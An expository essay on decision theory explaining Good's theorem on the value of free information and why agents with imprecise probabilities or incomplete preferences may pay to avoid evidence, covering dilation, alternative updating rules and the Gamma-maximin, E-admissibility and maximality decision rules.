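# The negative value of free information for agents with incomplete preferences or imprecise probabilities

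## Good's theorem and the agents it leaves out

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from each option. One such choice is whether to gather more information before acting, for example by running another experiment, taking a medical test or getting a second opinion. Gathering information usually takes money or time, which the agent must weigh against the chance of a better decision. Free information seems harmless, because the agent can ignore it if it turns out to be useless. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem to this effect for expected utility maximisers, agents who weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and take the option with the highest total. Such an agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides.

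Good's theorem does not cover agents whose evidence is too limited to fix one probability for every event, or agents who face two options and neither prefer one nor regard them as equally good. Many philosophers hold that a rational agent can be in either position. Yet under some of the decision rules proposed for these agents, an agent will sometimes pay not to be told something that bears on its decision. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, treat this as a real conflict. Imprecise beliefs seem permissible, but paying to avoid free evidence seems irrational, because any sensible person who expected the evidence to be unhelpful would disregard it and keep the money.

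### What counts as free

Free information is evidence that costs nothing to receive and changes neither the available options nor the utilities of their outcomes. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, count time and lost opportunities as costs, as well as money, so Good's theorem doesn't give people a reason to read everything on a subject before writing about it. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, gives the example of a driver at a red light, who should brake rather than deliberate, and adds that the information has to be true.

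The second half of the definition excludes information that changes how much an outcome is worth to the person who receives it. This answers a common objection, that people sometimes refuse true information even when it costs nothing. For example, you might refuse a friend's offer to tell you who the murderer is in the detective novel you are reading. Bradley and Steele answer that this offer isn't free, because reading the last chapter is worth less to someone who already knows the murderer. The same is true of the details of your own surprise party, and of a test result that a patient would rather not have because it would frighten her, since the fear is part of what she gets if she looks. Information meets this condition if, with the state of the world and the final act held fixed, the outcome is worth just as much to someone who looked first.

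The theorem also requires that looking not change the relevant facts. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990), illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry for later. He lights it to check that it is dry, which uses it up. Games with other players raise a similar difficulty. A poker player may well be worse off for having seen her opponents' cards if they know she has seen them, because they will play differently.

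### Why looking first cannot hurt

Good was answering a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Ayer was challenging the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence. On that view, a horse has one probability of winning relative to the news about its jockey and another relative to everything the bettor knows, and both are correct. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second. Good gave the practical answer that an agent who uses more evidence can expect to make better decisions. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the result in an unpublished note of the 1920s, and Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931. Leonard Savage (1954) and Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) also anticipated Good's three-page paper.

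Bradley and Steele illustrate the idea with a small example. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. You can bet on black, gaining 3 units of utility if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white, or you can decline and get 0. If you decide without further information, the bet has an expected utility of ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1. This is better than declining, so you bet.

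Now suppose you can learn the result of the coin toss first. You bet and gain 3 if the coin selected X, and you decline and get 0 if it selected Y. Before the toss, learning the result is therefore worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5.

| | Coin selects X | Coin selects Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act in each column | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

An agent who decides without looking must choose one row and gets its average, while an agent who looks first can choose the best entry in each column and gets the average of those entries. Good's theorem generalises this comparison to any number of acts and any free observation.

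For the general proof, let A stand for an act, H for a hypothesis about the facts that determine what each act is worth, and E for a possible result of the observation. Exactly one H is true and exactly one E will occur. The agent has a probability P(H) for each hypothesis, and U(A, H) is the utility of act A if H is true. An agent who chooses now takes the act with the highest expected utility, so the value of choosing now is

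V(now) = max over A of [ Σ over H of P(H) × U(A, H) ].

Suppose instead that the agent looks first and sees E. It then conditionalises, which means that it replaces each P(H) with the conditional probability P(H | E), its old probability for H on the supposition that E is true. With these new probabilities it takes whichever act is now best. Write g(A, E) for the expected utility of A by the new probabilities:

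g(A, E) = Σ over H of P(H | E) × U(A, H).

Before looking, the agent does not know which E it will see, so it weights each case by its probability:

V(learn) = Σ over E of P(E) × [ max over A of g(A, E) ].

To compare the two values, bring V(now) into the same form. By the law of total probability, P(H) is the sum over E of P(E) × P(H | E). Putting this into the first formula gives

V(now) = max over A of [ Σ over E of P(E) × g(A, E) ].

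As Skyrms remarks, the two expressions differ only in the order in which they take a maximum and a sum. Let A* be an act that is best for an agent choosing now. A* is still available after every possible observation, so for each E the best available act is at least as good as A*: max over A of g(A, E) ≥ g(A*, E). Multiplying both sides by P(E) and summing over all the results turns the left side into V(learn) and the right side into V(now), so V(learn) ≥ V(now). The two are equal only when some single act would be best whatever the result.

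Ahmed and Salow compare the theorem to choosing tax regimes. A government wants to maximise total income and must choose one regime for the whole country. It cannot do worse if it may choose a regime for each state separately, because it could still give every state the regime that was best nationally. In the theorem, each state of the country corresponds to a possible observation.

The value of information shrinks as the urns become more alike. If X holds eight black and two white marbles, and Y holds two black and eight white, the blind bet is still worth 1. On learning X you would bet, with an expectation of 2.2, and on learning Y you would decline, because the bet would be worth −0.2. Looking first is therefore worth 1.1. With seven black marbles in X and three in Y, the bet has positive value even from Y (0.2), so you would bet regardless. Looking first is then worth 1, the same as betting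 blind, so the information is useless but does no harm. The theorem concerns the value of looking as you judge it beforehand, so you can still get bad news. In the original example, you may learn that the marble comes from Y, and your expectation then falls from 1 to 0.

A graph that goes back to Ramsey shows why the inequality always holds in the same direction. Let p be your probability that the marble is black. The bet is worth 4p − 1 and declining is worth 0, so the value of your best act is zero until p reaches ¼ and then rises in a straight line. A graph made from the highest of several straight lines is convex, which means it can bend upwards but never downwards. Evidence can change p, but the average change is zero. In the first example, p goes from ½ to either 1 or 0, with equal chances. On a convex graph, the average height of two points is at least the height of the graph midway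 between them. Here those heights are 1.5 and 1, and the difference of 0.5 is the value of the information. Skyrms uses this argument to extend the theorem to less tidy kinds of learning, such as a glimpse in poor light that makes a proposition more likely but not certain. His main assumption is that the agent now expects its later probabilities to be, on average, the same as its present ones.

### The assumptions behind the proof

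Those steps rest on four assumptions about the agent. It has one probability function, P, and one utility function, U, so each act has a single expected utility. It is also certain that it will conditionalise on the evidence and that it will then take an act with maximal expected utility.

Skyrms illustrates the last two assumptions with two examples. A prisoner believes that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. A compulsive loser updates correctly and then takes the worst act available. Neither should want to observe anything before choosing, although both may have ordinary current probabilities and utilities. Neth argues that even sensible agents should have some doubt about their own future updating.

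Good's theorem also depends on Savage's version of decision theory, which separates acts from the states of the world, so that choosing an act gives no information about the state. Skyrms shows that without this separation an agent can turn down free information. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it along with a visible thousand dollars. A good predictor has put a million dollars in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take it alone. Some theorists value an act by what it indicates about the world, so they take only the opaque box. Suppose one of them is offered a free look inside, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer. After looking, he would take both boxes whatever he saw. But taking both boxes is evidence that the opaque one is empty, so he turns down the look.

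The proof also relies on the possible observations being mutually exclusive. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose hand points in one of sixty directions, which a glance can identify only to within one step. If the hand points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, two even numbers and one odd. So a glance always makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" more probable. Suppose the observer can buy a bet on either answer for 60 cents that pays a dollar if she wins. She declines both bets if she doesn't look, but she can foresee that if she looks, she will buy the losing one. Some epistemologists reject this description of what she learns from a glance, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that it is a serious candidate.

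An agent that observes exactly, updates without fail and can trust itself to act on its beliefs and values can still fall outside Good's theorem. If it has no single probability function, or no single utility function, there may be no act with the highest expected utility.

### Preference gaps and credal sets

Kay is choosing between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month course in oil painting, and she doesn't prefer either one to the other. She could be indifferent between them, in which case a slight improvement to one would make her prefer it. But she may prefer a seven-day holiday to the six-day one and still have no preference between the seven-day holiday and the course. If so, she has a preference gap, and her preferences are incomplete. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007). Hare (2010) describes the general pattern,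 which he calls insensitivity to "mild sweetening", in which someone prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, yet has no preference between A and B+, or between A+ and B.

Philosophers still disagree about whether one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal in value to another. There is much less dispute that people often treat very different options this way, if only because working out a common measure would be too much trouble.

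Gaps can also come from beliefs. An agent that knows only that an urn holds ten marbles, each black or white, might reasonably decline to give one probability for drawing black. Decision theorists represent its beliefs with a credal set, a set of probability functions. Here the set contains a function for each possible composition, with probabilities for black of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The earlier bet, which gains 3 on black and loses 1 on white, has an expected utility between −1 and 3 across the set, while declining is worth 0 throughout. Betting has the higher expected utility under the functions that correspond to three or more black marbles, and declining has the higher under the rest. This remains true if the prize rises from 3 to 3.1. So the agent has a preference gap between betting and declining, although it knows exactly what each outcome is worth to it.

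A credal set differs from uncertainty about which probability is correct because it gives the agent no weights with which to average the probabilities. If the agent thought the eleven compositions equally likely, it could average them to get a probability of ½ for black, and Good's theorem would apply.

We can represent Kay's values in the same way, with two utility functions and some illustrative numbers. The first function assigns 10 to the six-day holiday and 8 to the course. The second assigns 6 to the holiday and 9 to the course. An extra day at the beach adds 1 on both. Kay prefers seven days to six because both functions rank seven days higher. But the functions rank the holiday and the course in opposite orders, even with the extra day (11 against 8, and 7 against 9), so this small improvement doesn't make her prefer the holiday to the course. When an agent's probabilities and utilities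 are both imprecise, theorists use a set of pairs, each with one probability function and one utility function. The agent prefers one option to another when every pair gives the first a higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats each pair as one coherent way to complete the agent's preferences.

The set can be thought of as a committee. Each member has precise beliefs and precise values and would, alone, be an ordinary expected utility maximiser. The agent is the whole committee, and it has a preference only when all the members share it. Isaac Levi, an early advocate of imprecise probabilities, thought that they were a good model of group belief and that a single person can be conflicted in the same way as a group.

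The committee picture also shows where Good's argument stops applying. Two urns again hold ten marbles each, with ten black and ten white between them, but the split of colours in each urn is unspecified. Bradley and Steele introduce two committee members with extreme opinions. Mrs. Black is sure that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr. White is sure that they are all in Y. A fair coin selects the urn as before, so both give black a probability of ½ and value the blind bet at 1. Both would also like to learn which urn the coin selected, if they could then decide alone. Mrs. Black would bet if it was X and decline if it was Y, and Mr. White would do the reverse. Each values this opportunity at 1.5, as Good's theorem requires.

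But neither of them will decide alone. If the committee learns that the urn is X, its probability for black goes from an agreed ½ to 1 for one member and 0 for the other, and the members want opposite things. This is an instance of dilation, in which evidence makes beliefs less precise. The same happens if the urn is Y. Suppose the committee declines any bet to which a member objects. Someone will object after either result, so learning leads to no bet and a value of 0. If the committee stays ignorant, everyone agrees to bet, and the value is 1. Both members can work this out in advance, so they will agree to pay for the committee not to find out which urn it is, even though each would want to know if deciding alone.

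### Foreseeing one's own choices

Mrs. Black and Mr. White reach this conclusion by predicting what the committee will do later and taking that prediction as given. Theorists disagree about whether this is the right way to handle a series of choices. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, gives an everyday example that distinguishes this approach from others. At the start of a coffee break, she would most like to watch one episode of a TV show and then go back to work. Her second choice is to watch nothing, and her last is to watch two episodes, because the work would not get done. But after one episode she will want another, and after the second her original preferences will return and she will wish she had stopped at one.

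A myopic chooser ignores that prediction. She chooses the plan she likes best, watching one episode, but when the episode ends she follows her new preference and watches the second. She gets the outcome she liked least when she sat down. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will choose later and treats it as fixed. She sees that starting the first episode means watching two, compares two episodes with none, and leaves the TV off. She avoids the worst outcome but has a dull coffee break. A resolute chooser adopts the whole plan at the start and follows it. She watches one episode and stops, as she wanted to when she sat down.

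Resolute choice gives the best result by the preferences she had when the break began. The objection is that after the first episode she has to act against what she then prefers. The *Decision Theory* entry asks what this could even mean if a preference already takes account of everything that matters to the agent, including the importance of keeping to a plan. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier have defended resoluteness on the ground that agents who deliberate this way do better overall. Thoma replies that temptation changes how the agent judges plans as well as what she wants. By her preferences after the first episode, the best plan for the whole break was to watch two, so she has no obvious reason to grant that the original plan served her best.

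The myopic, sophisticated and resolute versions of the agent in Good's proof all behave alike, because the agent still wants to follow its original plan when the time comes. Before the coin toss, its best plan is to look, then bet if the urn is X and decline if it is Y. The economist Peter Hammond argued that only a fully Bayesian agent, with precise probabilities and utilities, can count on carrying out the plan that was best at the start in every series of choices.

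The differences do matter for the committee. It could plan to learn which urn the coin selected and then bet whichever urn it was. Beforehand, both members value this plan at 1, the same as betting without learning the urn. If they could rely on the committee to carry out the plan, they would have no reason to pay to avoid the information. They pay because they expect the committee to abandon the plan as soon as it learns the urn.

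The committee gave way to any objection, so its later choice was predictable. A more permissive committee might regard both betting and declining as admissible, meaning that its decision rule permits either, and nothing would determine which it chose. A sophisticated chooser then has no definite prediction to reason back from. Bradley and Steele found that earlier work had not explained how sophisticated choice should proceed in this situation. The answer affects whether such an agent is required to pay to avoid free information or only permitted to.

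## Dilation: how evidence can make beliefs less precise

Mrs. Black and Mr. White agreed on a probability of ½ until they learned which urn it was, so their trouble began before the committee had to decide anything. According to Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation*, Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld noticed this effect when they responded to Good's 1967 paper, and Good first described it in print in 1974. In 1993, Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of the effect and named it dilation.

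The definition uses two numbers. For an agent with a credal set, the lower probability of an event H, written low(H), is the smallest probability that any function in the set gives to H. The upper probability, high(H), is the largest. When the agent observes a result E, it conditions prior by prior, which means that it conditionalises each function in the set separately. The smallest and largest of the new values are low(H | E) and high(H | E). Now take an observation with several possible results, exactly one of which will occur. The observation dilates H if, for every possible result E,

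low(H | E) < low(H) ≤ high(H) < high(H | E).

In dilation, every possible result makes the agent's beliefs about H less precise, so the agent knows it will lose precision before it knows what it will see. This differs from the ordinary case in which one surprising result leaves someone less sure than before. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe dilation as a uniform loss of precision and point out the conflict with Good's theorem. An agent with a single probability function can't be in this position. Its probability for H can only rise, fall or stay the same, and if one result would raise it, some other result would lower it.

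### Two urns and a painted coin

Each of the committee's two urns holds ten marbles. If X holds k of the ten black ones, Y holds 10 − k. The credal set has one function for each value of k from 0 to 10. Before the agent knows which urn the coin has selected, the function for k gives

P(black) = ½ × k/10 + ½ × (10 − k)/10 = ½.

The k cancels, so all eleven functions give exactly ½. Each function gives k/10 if the agent learns that the urn is X, and (10 − k)/10 if the agent learns that it is Y.

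| Black marbles in X | Before | Urn is X | Urn is Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Mrs. Black) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0 (Mr. White) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The lower and upper probabilities of black are both ½ at first, but become 0 and 1 after either result. If an agent knew that each urn held at least three black marbles, its probabilities would dilate less, to a range from 0.3 to 0.7.

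The philosopher Roger White devised a case in which the evidence looks even less relevant. Jack has a fair coin and knows whether some proposition Q is true, while you have no idea about Q. He paints over both faces so that you can't tell heads from tails. Then he writes "Q" on one face and "not Q" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He tosses the coin and you see which face lands up. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

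Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, works through the answer. Take any function in your credal set and let q be the probability that it gives to Q. The toss is independent of Q, so there are four cases, with these probabilities:

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Q is true | "Q" shows: q/2 | "not Q" shows: q/2 |
| Q is false | "not Q" shows: (1 − q)/2 | "Q" shows: (1 − q)/2 |

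The face marked "Q" shows in two of the cases, and their probabilities add up to q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = ½. In only one of them did the coin land heads. So

P(heads | "Q" shows) = (q/2) ÷ ½ = q.

The same steps give P(heads | "not Q" shows) = 1 − q. Your probability for heads was exactly ½ before the toss, but after you see either face, it is as imprecise as your opinion of Q. If your probabilities for Q range from 0.1 to 0.9, so will your probabilities for heads.

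White meant this as an objection to imprecise probabilities, because you know that the coin is fair and seeing a painted face seems a poor reason to abandon ½ for heads. But once you see "Q", you know that the coin landed heads if and only if Q is true, so heads and Q must now have the same probability. If you keep ½ for heads, you must adopt ½ for Q, and you would have to do the same after seeing "not Q". You would then go from no opinion about Q to a precise one by watching a coin toss that has nothing to do with Q, which is stranger than dilation. White can avoid both results because he thinks that someone with no evidence about Q should have given it a probability of ½ from the start, but defenders of credal sets already disputed that.

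### Why the set spreads out

Each function in the set satisfies the requirements of Good's proof. For the function with q = 0.9, the probability of heads rises from ½ to 0.9 if "Q" shows and falls to 0.1 if "not Q" shows. These results are equally likely, so the average is still ½. For the function with q = 0.1, the probability instead falls to 0.1 after "Q" and rises to 0.9 after "not Q". The range across the set is therefore wide after either result, although no single function gives the highest value after both.

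The two ranges are misleading if you read them separately. Heads can have any probability between 0 and 1 after either face, but no function in the set gives it a probability of 0.9 after both, because each function's two values add up to 1. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, warn against the same misreading in a related puzzle.

The agent still knows that the coin was fair and that the urns held ten black marbles between them. But once it has seen the face, whether the coin landed heads depends on whether Q is true, and once it has learned that the urn is X, the probability of drawing a black marble depends on the contents of X. The agent has no precise probabilities for Q or for the contents of X, so its probabilities for heads and for a black marble, which were precise, become imprecise.

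### When dilation occurs

Suppose an observation dilates H, and consider the function that gives H its lowest probability after some result E. That probability is below low(H), so it is also below the probability the same function gave H before the observation. Under this function, E is therefore evidence against H. By the same reasoning, E is evidence for H under the function that gives H its highest probability after E. Dilation can therefore only happen if the agent's evidence leaves open whether E supports H or counts against it. Seidenfeld and Wasserman also proved in 1993 that if a credal set dilates, is closed and contains every mixture of its members, it must include a function under which H and E are independent. In the urn case, this is the function with five black marbles in each urn.

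If all the functions assign H the same probability beforehand and the observation has only two possible results, disagreement about the direction is also enough for dilation. A function that raises the probability of H after one result must lower it after the other, so either result leaves some functions above the original probability and others below it. The urns and the painted coin are both examples.

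If the functions start with different probabilities for H, an observation can move them in opposite directions without causing dilation. Suppose a set contains two functions, and both give a coin a 0.5 probability of landing heads. The first gives H a probability of 0.2, which rises to 0.3 after heads and falls to 0.1 after tails. The second gives H a probability of 0.8, which falls to 0.7 after heads and rises to 0.9 after tails. Tails widens the original range of 0.2 to 0.8, but heads narrows it to between 0.3 and 0.7.

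If H and E are independent under every function, the observation doesn't change the probability of H, so there is no dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler think that critics often miss this because the best-known examples seem to involve irrelevant evidence. In White's case the toss is independent of Q, but whether the coin landed heads is not independent of which face shows, except under the function with q = ½. The statistician Peter Walley gave a plainer example, in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Seeing the first toss dilates the probability of heads on the second from ½ to the whole range from 0 to 1. This is reasonable if you don't know how the tosses are connected. If you know that they are independent, your credal set should not have contained functions that make them dependent. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations,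 and Delayed Decisions*, call the resulting loss of precision "improper" dilation, since it comes from a badly specified set.

More data does not always eliminate dilation. Bayesians often rely on theorems showing that people with different priors come to agree in the long run, and Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, describe dilation as a short-run effect that others have contrasted with this convergence. But Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1997), in *Divisive conditioning*, found that in some models dilation persists as the data accumulate without limit.

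### Is the updating rule at fault?

All these results come from conditioning prior by prior, and there are other ways to update a credal set. Gong and Meng compare it with two of them, using the puzzle of the three prisoners. Adam, Ben and Carl are awaiting execution, and the authorities have chosen one of them at random to live. Adam asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. The guard is truthful and names Ben. If Carl is the one who will live, the guard had to name Ben. If Adam is, the guard could have named either, and nobody knows how he would choose. Let d be the probability that he names Ben in that case. Then

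P(Adam lives | guard names Ben) = (d/3) ÷ (d/3 + 1/3) = d/(1 + d).

As d varies from 0 to 1, Adam's chance varies from 0 to ½. The range is the same if the guard names Carl. Adam's chance was exactly ⅓ before he asked, so either answer dilates it from a single value to this range.

Conditioning prior by prior calculates P(H and E) ÷ P(E) for each probability function in the set, then takes the highest and lowest results. Dempster's rule, which comes from the theory of belief functions, and the Geometric rule take the extremes before dividing. Dempster's rule sets the new upper probability of H at high(H and E) ÷ high(E), and the Geometric rule sets the new lower probability at low(H and E) ÷ low(E). Each rule gets its other bound by applying its formula to not-H and subtracting the result from 1.

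| Rule | Guard names Ben | Guard names Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning prior by prior | 0 to ½ | 0 to ½ |
| Dempster's rule | ½ | ½ |
| Geometric rule | 0 | 0 |

Neither alternative dilates Adam's chance, but each moves it the same way whichever prisoner the guard names. Gong and Meng call this sure loss, because someone can sell Adam a set of bets that must lose him money. If he uses Dempster's rule, then before the guard speaks he will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if he dies, since he thinks this has a probability of ⅔. Afterwards he will pay 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if he lives, which he now thinks has a probability of ½. He has spent $1.05, and exactly one of the tickets will pay a dollar. Dempster's answer is correct after the guard names Ben only if he was certain to name Ben when he had the choice, and correct after he names Carl only if he was certain to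 name Carl, but these can't both be true.

Dempster's rule has another odd effect in an example that Gong and Meng take from the statistician Andrew Gelman. A boxer is about to fight a wrestler, and nobody has any idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness to both then reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. This has the same structure as White's painted coin. Conditioning prior by prior dilates the probability of heads, while Dempster's rule leaves it at ½ and gives the boxer ½ as well. It would give the same probabilities if the witness had reported the opposite. Gong and Meng call this contraction and find it as puzzling as dilation, because if every possible report would rule out the same probabilities, it is unclear why the agent did not rule them out before hearing any. They say Dempster's answer would make sense if the witness meant that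 the toss had decided the fight.

Conditioning prior by prior provably never produces sure loss or contraction. It gives the widest ranges of the three rules, so it dilates whenever either of the others does. If the starting range is 0 to 1, no observation with a lower probability above zero will ever narrow it under this rule. Switching between the other two rules does not help, because when an observation with two possible results dilates an event under one of them, it contracts the event under the other.

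Other proposals depart further from the original account. Henry Kyburg avoided dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, but Pedersen and Wheeler note that this conflicts with conditionalising. In *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, Hibshman and Weninger (2021) add further credal sets that represent confidence in the probability functions in the first set. They conjecture that at the highest orders these settle into a uniform distribution over the original set. If so, the agent ends up assigning weights to the probability functions, which credal sets were supposed to avoid.

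Dilation therefore seems a poor reason to abandon conditioning prior by prior. According to Gong and Meng, how worrying it is depends on what the probabilities are used for. A range that is certain to widen is a bad estimate of an unknown quantity. But if the range gives the prices at which an agent will bet, widening only means that the agent turns down some bets, whereas sure loss is intolerable.

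### Ignoring the observation

An agent could also ignore the evidence after seeing it. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern defend this in *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2004). They imagine a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some districts, but the doctor has no idea which. Many doctors would ignore the address.

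Suppose that two-thirds of patients with these symptoms have flu and that either mistake is equally bad. A doctor who always treats for flu is wrong a third of the time. If she instead conditions prior by prior on the address, her probability of flu ranges from 0 to 1. To minimize her worst-case expected loss (the minimax criterion, which is Gamma-maximin stated in losses), she then has to choose the treatment by tossing a coin, and she will be wrong half the time under every function in her credal set.

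Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the observation is minimax optimal in cases of this kind. All the functions agree on how common each disease is, so always treating for flu has the same expected loss under all of them. The set also contains a function under which address and disease are independent, and under that function no plan that uses the address can beat always treating for flu. Every other plan therefore has a worst case that is at least as bad.

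The proof assumes that the doctor knows nothing about how address and disease are related, and that the loss from a mistake doesn't depend on the address. It also applies only to worst-case loss. If the address revealed the disease perfectly, ignoring it would waste a lot of useful information, and Grünwald and Halpern accept that a criterion based on regret might favour using it. They found a similar trade-off for an agent who puts a uniform prior over the possible relationships and learns from past cases. In one example with four past cases, when the observation was irrelevant, this agent's expected loss was about 14% higher than that of an agent who ignored it. When the observation was perfectly informative, the learner predicted correctly and the other agent was wrong half the time.

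The later paper *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* explains why the best plan before an observation can differ from the best act after it. In its model, the agent plays against a bookie who picks a probability function from the credal set. If the bookie has to pick before the observation, the agent should follow the plan that was minimax optimal at the start. If the bookie can wait until after the observation, the agent should condition each prior on the evidence and then choose the act that minimizes worst-case expected loss.

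Suppose an adversary wants the marble to be white. If he has to fill the urns before the coin selects one, the chance of black is ½ whatever he does, because putting all the white marbles in X doesn't help him if the coin selects Y. If he can move the marbles after the coin has landed, he can fill the selected urn with white ones. An agent who learns which urn was selected, dilates and then prepares for the worst is protecting itself against this second adversary. In the example, the marbles are already in place when the coin lands, so the first case describes it better.

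Grünwald and Halpern's later theorem gives a more exact condition for when an agent can safely ignore an observation. For each probability the agent considers possible for the outcome, its credal set must include a function that gives the outcome that probability and makes the observation independent of the outcome. The Monty Hall problem does not meet this condition. A car is behind one of three doors, you pick one, and the host opens another that he knows has a goat behind it. He never reveals the car, so no function makes his choice of door independent of where the car is. You win two-thirds of the time if you always switch to the other closed door, but only a third of the time if you ignore what he shows you and choose among the three doors at random.

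### From wider beliefs to refusing evidence

The three prisoners problem has the same structure as the Monty Hall problem. Suppose that Adam, after hearing that Ben will die, may exchange fates with Carl. Adam's own chance of living has dilated to between 0 and ½, but Carl's is now between ½ and 1, so the exchange does not lower Adam's chance under any function in the set. If Adam plans to ask the guard and then swap with whichever of Ben and Carl the guard does not name, his chance of living is two-thirds under every function. Without the guard's answer it is one-third, whether he swaps or not. Adam should therefore want the answer, even though it is certain to dilate his beliefs about his own survival.

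Expecting to dilate does not by itself give an agent a reason to refuse evidence. The agent also needs a decision rule for cases where the functions in its set favour different acts. Pedersen and Wheeler note that Gamma-maximin can require an agent to turn down free evidence, while E-admissibility can permit this but never requires it. The agent must also predict, as the committee did, that it will follow its rule after seeing the evidence.

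## Three decision rules given the same offer of free evidence

Much of the debate about free evidence concerns three rules for choosing with a credal set: Gamma-maximin, E-admissibility and maximality. Agents with the same beliefs and update method can respond differently to the same offer of information because they follow different rules.

### What each rule permits

Write EU(A, P) for the expected utility of option A according to the probability function P. Gamma-maximin values each option by its lowest expected utility across the credal set, and selects the option whose lowest value is greatest:

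max over A of [ min over P of EU(A, P) ].

Gamma is a common name among statisticians for the set of priors, and economists know the rule as maxmin expected utility. E-admissibility permits an option A if

there is some P in the set such that, for every option B, EU(A, P) ≥ EU(B, P).

Maximality permits A if

for every option B, there is some P in the set such that EU(A, P) ≥ EU(B, P).

The definitions of E-admissibility and maximality differ only in the order of "there is some P" and "for every option B". *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) points out that under maximality, the probability function that ranks A at least as high as a rival may differ from rival to rival. E-admissibility requires a single function that ranks A at least as high as every rival. A committee that uses E-admissibility considers an option only if it is some member's favourite, while one that uses maximality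 considers any option unless the members all agree that some particular alternative is better.

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, 2008) gives an example in which the three rules disagree. Let its one uncertain event be rain tomorrow, and suppose the agent's probability for rain covers the whole range from 0.25 to 0.75. The agent can take a bet that pays 1 if it rains, a bet that pays 1 if it stays dry, or a sure 0.4.

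| | Rain has probability 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Bet on dry | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sure 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Gamma-maximin selects the sure 0.4, because either bet could be worth as little as 0.25. E-admissibility permits both bets and forbids the sure 0.4, because one of the bets is worth at least 0.5 whatever the probability of rain, so no probability function in the set ranks the sure 0.4 first. Maximality permits all three options. The sure 0.4 is better than the bet on rain if the probability of rain is below 0.4, and better than the bet on dry if it is above 0.6. Maximality doesn't require a single probability at which the sure 0.4 is better than both bets.

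### When maximality and E-admissibility agree

With only two options, each has only one rival, so the order of the two phrases makes no difference and the rules permit the same options. With more options, the rules can differ, even if the credal set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. For example, the set of probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75 is convex, but the rules still differ on whether the sure 0.4 is permissible.

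The agent must also be able to choose mixtures of its options, for instance by tossing a coin to decide between them. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, states that maximality and E-admissibility coincide when the set of options is convex in this way. In the rain example, an even mixture of the two bets is worth 0.5 whatever the probability of rain. Once that mixture is on offer, maximality forbids the sure 0.4, as E-admissibility already does, because the mixture is always worth more.

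Suppose that some option A is not E-admissible, so that for every function in the set there is an option better than A. A general argument treats the choice as a game in which an opponent picks the function to minimize your advantage over A. You have a winning reply to each pick, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem a single mixture of options beats A under every function. If that mixture is available, A is not maximal.

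The theorem requires the credal set to be convex, as well as the set of options. Suppose the credal set contained only the two probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. The even mixture of the two bets would be maximal, since no other mixture of them is better under both functions. But it would not be E-admissible, because the best option is the bet on dry under one function and the bet on rain under the other.

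Troffaes gives a larger example with a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. One of six options pays a sure 2.35. Gamma-maximin selects it and maximality permits it, but E-admissibility rules it out because no single probability of heads makes it best. Another option pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. An agent who picks between these two at random, with probabilities of 20% and 80% respectively, expects 2.4 however the coin lands. Troffaes thinks the sure 2.35 should perhaps not count as optimal, and sees this as a point in favour of E-admissibility, which never permits an option when such a mixture has a higher expected payoff however the coin lands.

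The objection is much weaker if the agent can't randomise, because it compares the sure payment with an option the agent doesn't have. Maximality is also more than a loose approximation to E-admissibility. De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, gives each rule a set of axioms that only that rule satisfies.

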